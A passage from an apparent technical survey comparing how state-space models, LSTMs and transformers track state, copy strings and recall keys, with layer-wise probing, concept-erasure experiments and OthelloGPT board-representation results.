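"Illusion" is too strong a word for what Merrill and colleagues prove, because state-space models can track some kinds of state exactly. For the lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons, a layer can multiply its state by 0 at either button, then add +1 for "on" or −1 for "off", and multiply by 1 at every other token. This layer needs only one number and is always right, however long the input. Sarrof and colleagues prove that multipliers between 0 and 1 are enough for every star-free language, the class this lamp belongs to. They describe these solutions as exact and straightforward, whereas transformers struggle to represent the same tasks exactly. State-space models can also handle various counting tasks and brackets nested to a limited depth.

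Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, show that state-space models with a fixed number of bits per number recognize only regular languages, and that counting without bound requires unlimited precision. They also find that expressive power varies a lot with the type of gate.

A Mamba network can also solve an order-dependent task without much help from its recurrent state. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, trained Mamba to apply two functions, named by adjacent tokens, to the number just before them. When they cut every path through the recurrent state from those three tokens to later ones, the answers hardly changed, because the short convolution had passed the information along. Jiang's results also suggest that Mamba relies on the convolution, since removing it lowered Mamba's score on shuffles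 of three objects by 12.64 percentage points.

### How often text needs the harder updates

Small changes in wording can decide whether a tracking problem is hard. Merrill and colleagues show that "swap ball 1 and 3" leads to the five-object problem, as do chess moves written as a starting square and a target square, but the format of an existing test of entity tracking in language models does not lead to it. Text also tends to use several tokens to describe one event, which gives a recurrent layer several updates per event. When Grazzi and colleagues spread each shuffle of five objects over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range stayed accurate for about 50 shuffles, whereas every model failed before 30 with one token per shuffle.

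The difference hardly affects average scores on standard language benchmarks. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Mamba-2, which can't track the lamp, averaged 55.7 percent, against 55.4 for a transformer, 55.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 56.4 for the basic Mamba-3. Mamba-3 differs from Mamba-2 in other ways, so its small lead may not come from its rotations. These averages could still hide failures on the rare passages that require tracking a toggle or a shuffle. When Grazzi and colleagues widened the range in a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, its predictions got slightly worse on general web text but better on code and mathematics, where such passages are presumably more common. Walker and Lyons found that the less expressive versions of three recurrent designs generally did worse on random chess games.

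Large models have so far used the linear designs. Lahoti and colleagues list several recent hybrids that combine attention with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers. Nonlinear recurrence is harder to scale. One way to avoid computing its states one after another is to guess them all at once and correct the guess repeatedly, but in 2024 Grazzi and colleagues still considered parallelizing such networks a significant challenge. In a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, the upper limit on $\beta$ determines whether those layers can toggle a lamp.

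## What does a fixed-size state lose that attention can look up?

The limits in the previous section come from how a recurrent network updates its state, and they apply even if the state has plenty of room. The state's fixed size is a separate limit. A recurrent network has to keep or discard each piece of information before it reaches the token where that information is needed, whereas a transformer's cache keeps a record of every token.

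### A board takes less memory than the game that produced it

Othello is a case where a small state loses nothing that matters. Any position fits in about 101 bits, plus one bit for whose turn it is. The 60 moves of a full game can come in up to $60!$ orders, so a record of the order can take up to $\log_2 60!$, or about 272 bits. (Most of these orders break the rules, so the true figure is lower.)

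Both limits are tighter for a given number of moves $t$. The move order takes at most $\log_2 \frac{60!}{(60-t)!}$ bits. The board takes at most $\log_2 \binom{60}{t} + t + 4$ bits, because the moves fill $t$ of the 60 open squares and each of the $t + 4$ discs has one of two colors.

| Moves played | Order of the moves, at most | Board, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 bits | 50 bits |
| 30 | 164 bits | 91 bits |
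| 60 | 272 bits | 64 bits |

A network that carries the board and the turn can discard the order of the moves and still predict legal moves perfectly, because the board and the turn are a sufficient statistic for which moves are legal. Recurrence suits tasks like this, where a fixed-size summary is enough. A string of 60 random letters has no such summary. If the network may have to repeat the string, its state must hold all 282 bits.

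Real recurrent states are far larger than this. Mamba-1 2.8B's take up about 84 million bits at 16 bits per number, enough for some 800,000 Othello boards. Pythia-2.8B's cache is larger than these states after 32 tokens, or after 38 if we also count the last three inputs that each of Mamba's convolution channels stores. At 2,048 tokens, the cache is 64 times as large as the recurrent states.

### Copying a string

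The best-known proof about the size limit is by Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*. A network reads $L$ random tokens from an alphabet of $D$, then a signal to copy, and has to write the string out again. From the signal onward, a recurrent network's output depends only on its state. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, the network can produce at most $|S|$ different outputs, but there are $D^L$ possible strings, so

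$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A model with a fixed-size state needs at least $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits of state to copy at least half of all strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols. This bound holds for both LSTMs and state-space models, whatever their update rule.

A two-layer transformer can copy a string with a width that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. It takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, finds the same $n$ tokens in the original and outputs the token that follows them there. This method can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice. The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained seemed to use it, since their accuracy began to drop when the strings contained repeated runs of five or more tokens.

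The experiments showed a much larger gap than the proof requires. A string of 300 random letters needs about 1,409 bits, which would fit in 89 numbers of 16 bits each. Yet Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as a transformer of the same size to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. An LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest the researchers managed to train, did not learn the task at that length. When trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, every design eventually copied strings of those lengths perfectly, but the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A transformer with a position encoding suited to the task stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

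Pretrained models differed in the same way. A Pythia with 410 million parameters was better than a Mamba with 2.8 billion at looking up a name in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain only about 2,300 bits, and Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the larger Mamba models had enough bits to store the text. They conclude that the transformer architecture makes copying easier to learn.

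They also varied whether the key to look up came before or after the text. Small recurrent networks did badly on texts longer than those in training when the key came after, but were perfect when it came first, since they could ignore everything that didn't match it.

### Looking up a value by its key

In *associative recall*, a network reads pairs such as A 2 C 3 F 9 and then a key, here C, and must answer 3. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found that this skill explains most of the gap in prediction quality between transformers and several rival designs on ordinary text. Tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but rare in training, such as a surname after a first name, made up 6.4 percent of tokens but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a rival called Hyena with 1.4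 billion.

Most of the models that *Zoology* compared with attention mixed tokens with filters that stay the same for every input, which makes it inefficient to connect a key to a query at an unpredictable distance. Mamba, which the study did not include, avoids that handicap because its updates depend on the input. *Zoology* also introduced a harder version of the test, with many queries per text, which researchers later used to benchmark new designs. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, reports that Mamba-1 did poorly on this version while Mamba-2 did well, even when both had a state of 16 numbers per channel. Performance therefore depended on more than the size of the state, even on a test of memory.

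Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how a trained Mamba stores the pairs. In a simplified, linear version of the model, the state is a sum of products of values and keys, and multiplying it by a query $q$ reads it:

$$H = \sum_n v_n k_n^{\top}, \qquad Hq = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n \cdot q)$$

If all the keys are perpendicular to each other, only the matching value survives. But keys made of $N$ numbers allow only $N$ perpendicular directions. With more keys than that, every lookup also returns a little of the wrong values. These errors partly cancel, and the chance of a correct answer to a single query is roughly

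$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $D$ is the model's width, $N_f$ the number of pairs, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary and $N = 16$, a success rate of 90 percent takes a width of about 50 for 16 pairs, 125 for 64 pairs and 425 for 256 pairs.

The memory therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues prove that no fixed-size state can improve on this growth rate. Full Mamba models showed the same growth rate with a somewhat better constant factor. In pretrained Mamba-2 models, accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew, and it fell least in the model with the largest state.

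### Writing out steps does not add memory

A chain of thought lets a transformer perform more sequential updates than it has layers. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that it does not help a recurrent network remember its input. Suppose one person runs the network over a list of $n$ tokens and gives only the final state to a second person, who then uses the network to look up the token at any position. If the network can answer correctly for every position, the second person can recover the whole list by restarting from that state for each one. The state must therefore contain as much information as the list. Any intermediate steps the network writes come from that same state, so they can't restore what it has lost.

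Some tasks require looking something up even when that isn't obvious, and one of their examples is deciding whether a graph is a tree (connected, with no loops). The graph has one point for each bit in a list, and each point is joined to one of two hubs, depending on whether its bit is 0 or 1. A final edge joins points $k$ and $k+1$. The graph is a tree exactly when bits $k$ and $k+1$ differ, because the two points then belong to different hubs. Since the final edge could join any neighboring pair, the network has to remember almost the entire list.

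Wen and colleagues also prove that adding one transformer layer on top of a recurrent network closes the gap. With that layer and a chain of thought, the network can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This is a theoretical argument for the hybrids that many developers now build. The lower bound applies to long inputs, and a recurrent network can still look things up in a text that is short relative to its state.

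### Failures with room to spare

The size of the state doesn't fully explain why recurrent networks fail at lookup, because they can fail even when the prompt specifies in advance what to keep. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested networks on phone books that name the person to look up before the list begins. The network then has to keep only one ten-digit number, about 33 bits. Their main model, a Mamba-2 with 8 billion parameters, has 56 layers, each with a recurrent state of 1,048,576 numbers. Its accuracy still declined as the phone book grew. Jelassi and colleagues had not seen this decline in small networks trained specifically for a question-first task.

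Marking the right entry with the word "target" in front of it more than doubled the model's accuracy on long phone books. The word made the entry no easier to store, so the difficulty was in identifying which entry mattered. Yarden and colleagues traced this to the step size $\Delta_t$, which controls how strongly a token enters the state. They ran the model on an unmarked phone book, but replaced the step sizes at the ten digits of the right number with those from the marked version. Accuracy rose to nearly the level of the marked version, and the reverse replacement lowered it just as much. Multiplying the step sizes at those ten digits by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 percent or close to zero.

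The step sizes were wrong because the relevant information arrived too late. Without the extra word, a linear probe on the residual stream needed nearly 10 layers to become most accurate at telling whether an entry was the right one. With the word, it needed only one or two. The step sizes began to differ between right and wrong entries only several layers later still, but correcting them helped most in the early to middle layers. A Mamba layer computes $\Delta_t$ only from its input, so it can't use its own state to check whether a name matches the question. An LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state, which might help here, but Yarden and colleagues did not test LSTMs. They also leave open how much of the problem comes from the design and how much from training.

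### A few heads do most of the looking up

Standard language benchmarks can also depend on lookup. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, requires the letter of the right answer, so a model has to match its answer to the letter beside it. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that pretrained transformers and Mamba models both do this in two steps. A *gather head* collects each option into the last token of its line. In a later layer, an *aggregate head* at the end of the prompt reads those tokens and selects the right one.

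A transformer, Llama-3.1-8B, still scored 66 percent on MMLU after its upper layers were removed, along with all but one head in each of the last two remaining layers. Disabling either of those two heads reduced the score to about 25 percent, the level of guessing, but hardly changed scores on tests that don't require answering with a letter. The drop was so large partly because the pruning had removed other heads that could have compensated. In the full model, disabling the aggregate head lowered accuracy on lookups in a 20-entry dictionary from 85.6 to 62 percent.

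The Mamba models' heads were less precise, picking up neighboring tokens along with the ones they needed, and the models used more heads. One aggregate head was enough for 98 percent of the pruned Llama's MMLU score, but a pruned Mamba-2 model needed two heads for 95 percent, and a pruned Mamba-1 model needed four heads for 86 percent.

Bick and colleagues measured how much this matters by training Mamba-2 layers one at a time to imitate the layers of Llama. The resulting model scored 64 percent on the knowledge tests, against Llama's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, against 67. Putting back the one Llama layer with the main aggregate heads raised the MMLU score to 50 percent, while most other replacements had little effect or lowered it. Hybrid models seem to learn on their own to aggregate in their attention layers. In Zamba2-7B, which has a few attention layers among its Mamba-2 layers,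 disabling aggregation in nine attention heads cut the MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 percent.

The imprecision seems to depend more on how sharply a head can separate one token from its neighbors than on the fixed-size state, which Bick and colleagues blame. A question with four options is short, and its answer takes two bits, so a lack of room is unlikely to be the reason.

### The short convolution as a second route

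Transformers usually solve associative recall by *induction*. An early layer copies each key to the position of its value, and a later layer finds the position with the matching key and outputs the value there. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested whether small networks of other designs also use induction. They replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original activations at one position before the second layer. In the transformer, restoring the value's position recovered the correct answer. In most of their Mamba networks, this had no effect, but restoring the query's position recovered the answer, so the first layer had already done the whole lookup.

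Inside that layer, the short convolution carried information about the key forward, usually to the position of the *next* key, and the state-space update did only the retrieval. An experimenter who looks for each pair at the position of its value, as in a transformer, could therefore miss it in Mamba. Without the convolution, Mamba failed the task. In a second task, where the distance between key and value varied, Mamba succeeded without the convolution and learned two-layer induction, as transformers do.

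The convolution can also hurt performance. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* describes a task in which the network has to match three numbers with the same three in reverse order. Mamba had trouble with this, while a transformer did it easily. Mamba improved a lot when the experimenters added a path for the input to bypass the convolution and reach the state-space update directly, again without a larger state.

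### What happens to old content

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested recall in Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest could recall a five-digit number almost perfectly from anywhere in a text of that length. In texts longer than 16,000 tokens they mostly failed, even when the number had appeared very recently. This differs from what one would expect of a recurrent state, where a token's influence depends on the product of all the multipliers since, so that old tokens fade and recent ones remain clear.

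The models had not learned to forget old tokens. In one layer, three of the first eight heads kept the first token at more than 99.7 percent of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, about two thirds of that strength would remain after a million tokens. Old entries pile up and interfere with every lookup, as in Koren and colleagues' formula. Weakening the old entries by hand, or subtracting everything outside a sliding window, reduced the damage without retraining.

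*Stuffed Mamba* attributes this to the state being too large for the training texts. If everything in a text fits in the state, the network doesn't learn to discard anything. The training length at which Mamba-2 began to forget properly grew in proportion to the size of its state. After further training on longer texts, a model with 370 million parameters could find the five-digit number in a text of 256,000 tokens. This is an easy test, though, because the rest of the text is filler and almost none of it needs storing.

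A later experiment casts doubt on the role of state size. Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, trained small Mamba-1 networks to redraw a handwritten character from randomly chosen patches. Whatever the state size, quality peaked at about twice the training length and collapsed at about four times. The networks seemed to learn a rate of forgetting suited to the lengths they had seen. When the input switched to a second image, a network trained on up to 1,024 patches soon lost all trace of the first, while one trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of it after 8,192 new patches. These networks were tiny and had no convolution, so they may not behave like Mamba-2 language models. In both studies, training length strongly affected how long old content survived.

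## In which layers can the state be read, and does the network use it there?

A design that can hold a state may hold it in any of its layers. One LSTM layer is enough to track the lamp, so a four-layer LSTM could track it in any of the four. Jiang compared five designs layer by layer on the same tasks, then tested whether the networks use what the probes detect.

### Three tasks and five designs

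The main networks have four layers of width 128. The transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 have about 830,000 parameters each, the LSTM 530,000 and the GRU 398,000. Two of the tasks are parity and the composition of shuffles of three objects ($S_3$), here built from one swap and one rotation.

The third task uses a *Dyck language*, the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets. Dyck-2 has two types of bracket, so it contains ([]) but not ([)]. After each bracket, the network has to give the current depth, which is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10. For the string ([]), the depths are 1, 2, 1 and 0. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, regardless of type.

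The networks trained on 50,000 sequences of 40 tokens, with the correct answer given at every position. At 120 tokens, the longest test length, the LSTM was 100 percent accurate on parity, Mamba 77 percent and the transformer 67 percent. On bracket depth, their accuracies were 62, 52 and 37 percent. To check larger models, Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M (24 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers) on the same tasks, and Pythia-410M (24 layers) on bracket depth only.

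### Probe accuracy by layer

A linear probe read the residual stream after each layer. Guessing is right half the time on parity but only one time in 11 on bracket depth, so the table shows $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is the probe's accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each score is an average over four training runs.

| Task | Design | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
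|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| | Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| | GRU | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| $S_3$ | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| | Mamba-2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
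| | GRU | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Mamba-2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | GRU | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Jiang reports that on parity and $S_3$, the state becomes readable mainly at the last layer in the recurrent designs, while the transformer builds it up gradually. The pattern reverses on bracket depth, where the state is readable from the first layer in the transformer and builds up over the layers in the recurrent designs.

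The reversal is clearest between parity and bracket depth, and weaker elsewhere than this summary suggests. On $S_3$, the transformer's profile is almost the same as Mamba-2's. On parity, the transformer's score at layer 3 ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across runs, and in one GRU run parity was fully readable at layer 1. On bracket depth, every design had caught up by layer 2. In the larger models, the difference extends over more layers. On counting open brackets in Python code, Pythia-160M came within one percentage point of its best probe accuracy 55 percent of the way up its stack, and Mamba-130M did so 83 percent of the way up.

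The near-perfect scores at layer 4 are expected, because these networks have to output the state itself and little more than a linear output layer follows layer 4. Any network that answers correctly must have made the state linearly readable by then. We can learn how it did so only from the lower layers.

Intermediate probe scores can also mean different things. In some of the models that Li and colleagues trained on $S_3$, a lower layer contained the complete state, but only for short sequences. In the models that first determined whether the permutation was odd or even, a probe at about layer 2 gave the correct order a probability of one third, so that layer had narrowed six possible orders to three.

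### Why the order of the designs changes

Attention is well suited to computing bracket depth. A head that attends evenly to the prefix, with the value +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, outputs the depth divided by the number of tokens. The MLP in the same layer can then recover the depth. The trained transformers seem to do roughly this, since all four heads in the first layer attended almost evenly to the prefix, with slightly more weight on recent tokens. Parity takes more nonlinear computation because the network also has to determine whether a count is odd.

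This doesn't explain why bracket depth becomes readable only at later layers in the recurrent designs, because one recurrent layer could keep the depth as a running count. The form in which they store the depth may be part of the reason. At Mamba's first layer, a small nonlinear probe was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the linear one.

A layer profile also depends on what the network has to output. Jiang trained two groups of networks on the same strings, one to output the type of the innermost open bracket and the other to output the depth. Linear probes were then used to predict the type from both groups, on test cases where neither the token counts nor the last four tokens revealed it. The scores here are plain accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

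| Network and training target | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, type | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mamba, type | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Transformer, depth | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mamba, depth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the same strings, the transformer has the depth at layer 1 but builds up the type gradually. Networks trained on depth barely record the type. The choice of which positions to grade also matters. The first group had to name the type only at selected closing brackets. When a transformer instead had to name the next valid closing bracket wherever one was due, its score at layer 2 rose from 0.73 to 0.99.

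So a profile describes a design on a particular task with a particular training target, and nobody has yet found a rule that predicts it. Jiang wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training any networks on them, and none held for both the transformer and Mamba. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, the contrast between training on type and training on depth also disappeared once the models were matched for task accuracy.

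### Other comparisons across depth

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, probed 21 pretrained language models, including transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, for the position of a question's answer in the prompt. Accuracy peaked before the last layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, and between one third and two thirds of the way up in 35 of them. These results don't support a rule that recurrent designs keep their information until the last layer. The designs differed more in peak accuracy than in the depth of the peak. For finding one pair in a list of 35, peak accuracy averaged 94 percent in transformers, 65 percent in recurrent models and 99 percent in hybrids.

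Two other studies found their best results at a similar depth. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the output of each layer of Pythia, Mamba and BERT as input for 32 tasks such as classification and clustering, and layers around the middle usually gave the best results in all three designs. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) probed seven 18-layer models for retrieved information and found that accuracy typically peaks at intermediate layers, whether the model uses attention, Mamba-2 or another recurrent layer.

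Language models probably differ from the four-layer networks because they were trained on different targets. The four-layer networks had to output the quantity a researcher is probing for, whereas a language model's last layers prepare a prediction of the next token, which may not require that quantity.

On associative recall, Mamba, a recurrent model, usually does the whole lookup in its first layer, while transformers need a second. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in three-layer networks. This result comes from interventions rather than probes, so it also shows where the network uses the information.

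### Why removing one direction is a poor test

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure the harm to the task. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Researchers who try to remove a quantity from a layer take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the quantity, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the quantity is gone.

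Jiang gives an example in which removing a probe's direction doesn't remove the state. Let $y$ be +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and suppose that a layer stores it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. A probe that uses the first number has the direction $\hat w = (1, 0)$. Removing that direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new probe with the direction $(0, 1)$ still reads the lamp perfectly. If the later layers use the first number, the network fails at its task, and if they use the second, its performance doesn't change. Neither result tests whether the network can do without the lamp's state, because $h'$ still contains it.

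In the trained networks, too, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 cases after one direction was removed. On bracket depth, the networks still lost close to a third of their task accuracy, although a new probe could read the depth as well as before. On parity and $S_3$ they lost at most 4.9 percent, but neither result shows whether the networks needed the state.

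The failure in the example depends on which direction the probe used. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the usual training losses exactly when every class has the same average activation. In the example the averages are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Removing the direction between them, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, moves both averages to $(0, 0)$, so removing one direction is enough. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that one direction is enough for any two-way target if the activations are first rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. A probe's direction can differ from the direction that separates the averages, and removing it then leaves information behind.

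### Erasing a whole subspace

Jiang instead uses *iterative nullspace projection*, an older method. It removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing or it has removed 100 directions. The experimenter then removes all these directions from the running network. Removing up to 100 of 128 directions could break a network for unrelated reasons, so the control removes the same number of random directions.

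The table shows what share of its above-chance accuracy each network lost, with the loss from removing random directions in brackets. For bracket depth, it shows the effect of removing 32 directions, because removing 100 random ones already did a lot of damage.

| Design | Parity | $S_3$ | Bracket depth, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.83 (0.04) |
| Mamba | 0.46 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.56 (0.03) |
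| Mamba-2 | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.01) |
| LSTM | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.57 (0.28) |
| GRU | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.14) |

The networks that had seemed unaffected by losing one direction now lost most of their ability on parity and $S_3$. Jiang concludes that they depend on the representations the probes read.

Some of these results are weaker than they look because the erasure was often incomplete. After 100 directions were erased from the LSTM, a new probe still identified the parity correctly 86 percent of the time, so the network's failure there is as ambiguous as a failure after losing one direction. The clearest parity result is for Mamba-2, where a new probe was correct 52 percent of the time and the network had a loss of 0.97.

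The layer also affects how informative an erasure is. For parity and $S_3$, the erasure took place after the last layer in every design except the GRU, where the layer varied between runs. Only the output stage reads the last layer's vector, so a complete erasure there should ruin the answers almost by definition. The bracket depth results are more informative in this respect because the erasure took place in layers 1 to 3, before other layers had run.

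Mamba's result on parity is the exception. Its average loss was 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across runs. In one run, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4 percent accuracy, but the network solved the task as well as before. The output layer must have used information that the probe missed. The final normalization is nonlinear and may have made parity readable again, or the probe may have missed a usable direction. Jiang doesn't treat this result as a property of Mamba. The pretrained Mamba-130M lost 0.89 on parity and Pythia-160M lost 0.71, while removing random directions led to a loss of less than 0.03 in either model. Even with 256 directions removed, though, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 erasures in these larger models.

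Iterative projection also removes far more than it has to. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested it on BERT's knowledge of parts of speech. Erasing 45 word classes took 765 projections and cut word prediction accuracy from 94 to 15 percent, but 765 random projections cut it to 5 percent. LEACE erased the classes by removing only 45 directions, which cut accuracy to 71 percent, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94 percent. Jiang's results pass the comparison with random projections that the iterative method failed on BERT, but repeating them with LEACE would show how much of the damage comes from losing the state alone.

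A different kind of test replaces one state with another instead of removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that these counterfactual edits change the target more completely and reliably than removal does.

### The most readable layer is not always the most fragile

In the fine-tuned models, Jiang also removed each layer's probe direction in turn. This shows where disturbing the representation does the most harm, but it does not test whether the network needs the state. On bracket depth, removal did the most harm at a layer well below the one where the probe did best.

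| Model | Layer with the best probe | Accuracy lost there | Most fragile layer | Accuracy lost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 19% | 8 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 4% | 10 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 1% | 20 | 46% |

The losses are again shares of the accuracy above guessing. They varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points at the most fragile layers. A likely reason for the pattern is that a change in a middle layer affects everything computed from it, including at later positions, while a change after the last layer affects only one answer.

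The two layers are sometimes the same. In Pythia-160M, both were the last layer on parity and $S_3$, although the losses were under 4 percent. Naming a single best layer can also be misleading when several are tied. In the four-layer Mamba, the best probe for bracket depth was at layer 3 in two runs and layer 4 in the other two. Removing the probe's direction caused a loss of 12 to 14 percent at layer 3 and none at layer 4, which could be mistaken for a difference between the networks.

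Skipping whole layers gives a third kind of profile. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, found that transformers perform worst without their early layers, especially the first, and Mamba models perform worst without layers near either end. Skipping a layer removes everything it does, so this test can't locate a particular state.

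### Matching the tensors, and the state the probes don't read

A probe and an intervention have to use the same tensor, but in both models they can end up using different ones. Mamba has separate output and residual tensors. In Pythia, the last vector in the standard list of hidden states is taken after the final normalization, while an intervention on the last block changes the vector before normalization. An earlier analysis, which suggested that the pretrained Mamba had no fragile layer on bracket depth, removed directions from a tensor on which the probe had not been trained. With matching tensors, Mamba's largest loss was bigger than Pythia's.

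Jiang solves this by recording the stream $h$ after each block and making every change through the block's output. If the stream entering the block is $r$ and the stream leaving it should be $h'$, the block has to output $h' - r$. The choice of tensor matters even within a block. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that, across more than 144,000 probe evaluations, choosing both the layer and the part of the block gave substantially better results than choosing the layer alone.

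All these probes read the residual stream after a block, not the recurrent state inside it. This is the main limitation for recurrent designs, and matching the tensors doesn't remove it. Removing the lamp's state from the stream after block 2 leaves block 2's recurrent state intact, and the next position can still use it. A state-space block could update its state at every T while setting $C_t$ to zero until a "?" arrives. A probe on the stream would then not find the answer at the T's, although the block was carrying it. Wang and Reid read Mamba-2's recurrent states directly and recovered intermediate concepts better from them than from the residual stream in all six of their task families.

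Jiang ran Mamba-130M on one sequence and replaced the residual stream at a single position, after layer 23 of 24, with the vector from another sequence. This restored 97.5 percent of the difference in the score for the other sequence's parity, even though the last block's recurrent state still came from the original sequence. The residual stream at that point nearly determines the current answer, but to test what the network carries to the next position, an experimenter would have to change the recurrent states as well.

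## What happens when both kinds of network learn the same board game?

Parity and bracket depth each require tracking a single number. A board has 64 squares, and one move can change several of them, so board games test whether a network can accurately track a much larger state. Researchers can also train a network only on lists of moves and then check whether it has learned to track the board.

### How OthelloGPT represents the board

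OthelloGPT is the best-known network of this kind. It has a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters, and it learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). In Othello, a new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs then change color.

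Nanda and colleagues fitted separate probes after each layer. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly.

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
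| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

Always guessing the most common content of each square at that point in the game gets 61.8 percent.

The two linear probes differ so much because a disc's color depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. As with the lamp's parity, no weighted sum of the two facts gives the color, but a small nonlinear probe can combine them. A probe that recognized the empty squares and guessed the color of every disc would score roughly 75 percent, since about half the board is empty on average over a game.

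Even 99.5 percent per square leaves about one wrong square in every three positions, so the probe often misses the exact board.

To test whether the network uses this code, Nanda and colleagues edited it. For example, they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. If the edited position had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most likely moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 test cases, the average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. When they changed an occupied square to "empty", the average fell further, from 2.73 to 0.02.

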